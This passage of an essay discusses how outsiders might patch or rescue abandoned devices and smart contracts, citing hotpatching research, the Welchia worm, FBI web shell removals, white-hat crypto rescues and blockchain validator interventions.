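| RapidPatch | Major published flaws in four operating systems; it could patch over 90% | Under 8 microseconds on average | 64 KB of memory, a 64 MHz processor, and the patching software built into the firmware |
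| AutoPatch | 62 real flaws on four devices; it fixed over 90% | Under 12.7 microseconds on average | Patch points that the compiler adds before release |
| Patchlings | Real flaws in two operating systems, on one automotive board | About 3 to 4 microseconds | Hooks in the source code before release |

A PLC's cycle takes milliseconds or longer, so these delays are rarely the obstacle. The obstacle is usually the software requirement in the last column, because a device that left the factory without that software can get it only through a firmware update, which its owner can't obtain. Hotpatching in this form helps owners who can't stop a machine, but does little for owners whose device's maker has gone. Niesler and colleagues also intended their patches as a stopgap until the next full update, which an abandoned device will never get.

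*ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2022) corrects control programs directly in the memory of a running PLC, without any preparation by the manufacturer. It fixed all 24 of the deliberately flawed programs written to test it. It requires administrator access and at least one input known to trigger the flaw. It repairs the plant's own control program, not the manufacturer's firmware underneath. Process engineers still have to check on a spare controller that each patch is correct.

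### Certification, and patches written by AI

A patch can work and still be unusable because nobody will certify it. Car makers may need months to revalidate an update under ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard. Liu and colleagues limit each patch to named tasks and a fixed time budget, so engineers have less to recheck. But they leave certification to the manufacturer and expect it to sign each patch. An owner who installs an outsider's patch on certified equipment may be held responsible for any accident that follows.

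There is a market for unofficial patches when many people run the same software. The company 0patch (2026) sells small patches for versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer updates, and has promised to cover Windows 10 for five years. The owner of an old pump controller is unlikely to find such a service, because too few customers would share the cost of each patch.

AI could lower that cost. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest, seven AI systems patched 43 of 54 planted flaws in open-source programs without human help, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* (2025). *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites another benchmark in which AI agents were notably better at patching than at exploiting. Results look much worse in Huang and colleagues' tests on smart contracts, where the strongest agent's patches often broke legitimate transactions. The difference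 may be partly due to how strictly each test checked that the program still worked.

The contest entrants also had source code, which outsiders repairing old firmware usually lack. Testing on physical equipment remains slow and risky, as Forescout found when it permanently destroyed a controller.

### Cleaning up a machine without asking its owner

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later a second worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried, not always successfully, to install Microsoft's patch.

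Welchia's traffic overloaded networks, including those of the US Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The staff director of the Navy's network called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services for 50,000 computers nearly stopped. But Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that the network didn't fully crash and staff could still use the programs on their own machines.

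The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it that same week. The defensive worm Welchia's author could not have known this, and nobody at the Navy could ask the author to stop. In *Re*, a mailing-list post, the computer scientist Weaver (2003) said the episode should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That conclusion also applies to unpatchable devices, because a self-spreading program gives its author no chance to test each machine, warn its owner or limit the damage. Forcing changes onto pump controllers this way would be far more dangerous than slowing an office network.

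The FBI intervened much more narrowly in 2021. That January and February, hacking groups broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained. With a court's approval, the FBI made the servers delete the remaining web shells and changed nothing else, according to Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021). The FBI did not tell the owners beforehand or ask for their consent, TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports.

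A judge had reviewed the plan, and deleting an intruder's file is much less likely to break a server than altering the owner's software. This cautious approach left the flaw in place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* warned that owners might still have to patch their servers and expel the hackers.

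In December 2023 the FBI, with court approval, deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that hackers linked to the Chinese state had taken over. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. The FBI also blocked the malware from reconnecting, but only until the owner restarted the router. Removing an intruder from an unsupported device leaves the weakness in place, so another attacker can exploit it.

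### Moving the money first

On 19 July 2017, thieves took about 153,000 ether, then worth around $30 million, from three Parity wallets. Other wallets had the same flaw, and anyone could look up their balances. Volunteers called the White Hat Group emptied the rest before the thieves could, taking about 377,000 ether, worth roughly $80 million, and a large quantity of other tokens. They publicly announced what they had done and returned the assets to the owners in new wallets without the flaw.

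This is probably the clearest success among white-hat rescues, in which rescuers take funds intending to return them. The thefts had already started, so the danger was plain, and the owners got their money back. But the rescue didn't protect owners permanently, because the library that Parity's corrected wallets depended on was destroyed four months later.

Rescuers also saved funds after the Balancer theft of November 2025. Balancer's plan for returning the rescued funds offered outsiders 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per operation, if they passed an identity check. Certora, which had helped Balancer empty some of the vulnerable pools, was already under contract to Balancer and got no such reward.

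Balancer could set these terms because it had already adopted the safe-harbour agreement published in 2024 by the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit group of blockchain security researchers. A project that adopts the agreement names the contracts covered, an address for rescued money and the reward, and promises not to sue rescuers who send the money to that address. The agreement applies only when a theft is under way or imminent, so it does not protect someone who finds a latent flaw and empties the contract as a precaution.

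The agreement settles the rules before an emergency, and a thief can't easily claim its protection afterwards. Its weak point is that the project consents on behalf of depositors, many of whom will never have read the terms, and can't bind prosecutors. An abandoned contract also has nobody left to adopt the agreement. A company closing a service could adopt it before leaving, but somebody would still have to look after the recovery address for years.

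### When the blockchain's operators step in

The people who run a blockchain can undo what a contract has done if enough of them agree. Ethereum's best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract. It collected about $150 million in ether in the spring of 2016. On 17 June a thief moved about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million, into an account that the fund's own rules locked for several weeks. Volunteers used that time to move most of the remaining ether out of the thief's reach.

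On 20 July Ethereum changed its software to transfer the ether into a new contract, from which investors could claim refunds. In an informal vote beforehand, weighted by ether held, 87% supported the change, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Opponents kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, which did not reverse the theft.

In 2018, ether holders refused to make an exception for the frozen Parity wallets like the one Ethereum had made for The DAO. Unlike the theft from The DAO, the Parity freeze could not profit anyone. The DAO had also held about a seventh of all ether, so its failure threatened the whole network. Owners of ordinary immutable contracts can't expect Ethereum to make an exception for them.

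Smaller blockchain networks intervene more readily. On 22 May 2025 thieves took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. They moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, trapped about $162 million by refusing transactions from the thieves' addresses. A week later, validators with 90.9% of the voting power approved a software change that moved the trapped money into a shared account without the thieves' signatures. Cetus reopened in June, using its own reserves and a loan to cover much of the remaining loss.

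During the Balancer theft, Berachain's operators stopped their whole blockchain to protect an exchange that had copied Balancer's code. Nobody on Berachain could make a payment until a software change let the network restart. A bot operator who was holding the exchange's money returned it. On Polygon, validators blocked the thief's transactions to freeze about $100,000, and Sonic changed its own currency so that its foundation could blacklist an address and empty it, as Bankless reports.

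Speed matters most here, because operators can only freeze funds that are still on their network. Sui's validators could not freeze the $60 million that had reached Ethereum. The DAO's investors were lucky that the fund's rules delayed the thief.

Bankless also asks what would stop a regulator from demanding the same powers. It cites the lending site Oasis, which in 2023 obeyed an order of the High Court of England and Wales and used its admin key to take back $225 million stolen from the Wormhole bridge. A court could order the same kind of seizure from someone who had stolen nothing, on Oasis or on any network that can rescue its users.

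### The argument from certain exploitation

Rescuers usually justify taking other people's money by saying that a thief would certainly have taken it. If the theft is certain, moving the money first can only help the owner.

The argument actually needs less than certainty. Let p be the chance that thieves take the money before its owner can protect it. Let s be the share that a rescue is expected to lose, through mistakes, interference or a rescuer who keeps the money, and b the share paid as a reward. A rescue leaves the owner better off on average when:

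p > s + b

With a reward of 10% and an expected loss of 5%, a rescue is justified if p, the chance that someone exploits the flaw before the owner can act, exceeds 15%. Arguments for rescue often go wrong by using the chance over a longer period. Suppose people find a given flaw at a rate of 0.2 a year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that someone else finds it within ten years is about 86%, so it is fair to predict that it will be exploited, but the chance within the next two days is only about 0.1%. A finder who can reach the owner in two days should therefore call the owner. If a contract's depositors are anonymous and nobody holds a key, there may be no one to call, and the ten-year figure is then the relevant one.

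When flaws become easier to find, theft becomes more likely, but a rescuer still can't tell how likely it is for a particular flaw. In the Parity case the thefts had begun, so more theft within the next few hours was almost certain. A researcher who alone knows of an unexploited flaw has no comparable evidence. After a successful rescue, nobody can learn whether a thief would have come, so rescuers can go on believing that they were right every time.

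Rescuers also decide for themselves whether their actions are justified, sometimes with a large reward at stake, and outsiders can find it hard to judge their intentions. In August 2021 someone took about $610 million from the Poly Network bridge, returned nearly all of it over the following weeks and claimed to have meant to do so from the start. The SEAL agreement reduces this problem by setting the reward and the destination of the funds beforehand. A court is a better judge but can be too slow. The FBI's court-approved 2021 operation came weeks after the break-ins, and thieves can empty a contract in minutes. When no attack is under way, there is usually time for an independent group to confirm the danger, and a rescuer who skips that step deserves less trust.

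Rescues can fail. In 2020 two researchers tried to save about $12,000 that someone had left exposed on Ethereum, and an automated bot copied their attempt and took the money. A month later another group saved about $9.6 million from a flawed contract, but only after a company that produced Ethereum's blocks agreed to help keep the rescue private. A visible rescue can also alert thieves to every other contract with the same code. If many small contracts share a flaw, a rescuer who can't move all the money at once may leave the remaining depositors worse off. The expected loss can therefore be much larger than the owner of any one contract would guess.

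Rescuers have little legal certainty. American and British computer crime laws make unauthorised access an offence even when the motive is good. It is less clear whether calling a public smart contract counts as unauthorised, because the contract accepts calls from anyone. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, including work to correct a flaw. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop an owner from suing, and it probably doesn't cover moving millions of dollars. In some civil-law countries, including France and Germany, a person who usefully looks after someone else's affairs without being asked can claim expenses, but must act in the owner's interest and hand over what they hold.

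Returning rescued funds to their owners can be difficult. After Ethereum split in 2016, the volunteers who had rescued The DAO's ether also held its counterpart on Ethereum Classic. They tried to trade those coins and return the value to investors, but an exchange blocked the trades, and they eventually returned the coins instead. Some owners never claim their funds. Nearly ten years after the split, about 75,000 ether from The DAO was still unclaimed, and in January 2026 its custodians announced that they would invest it and spend the income on Ethereum's security.
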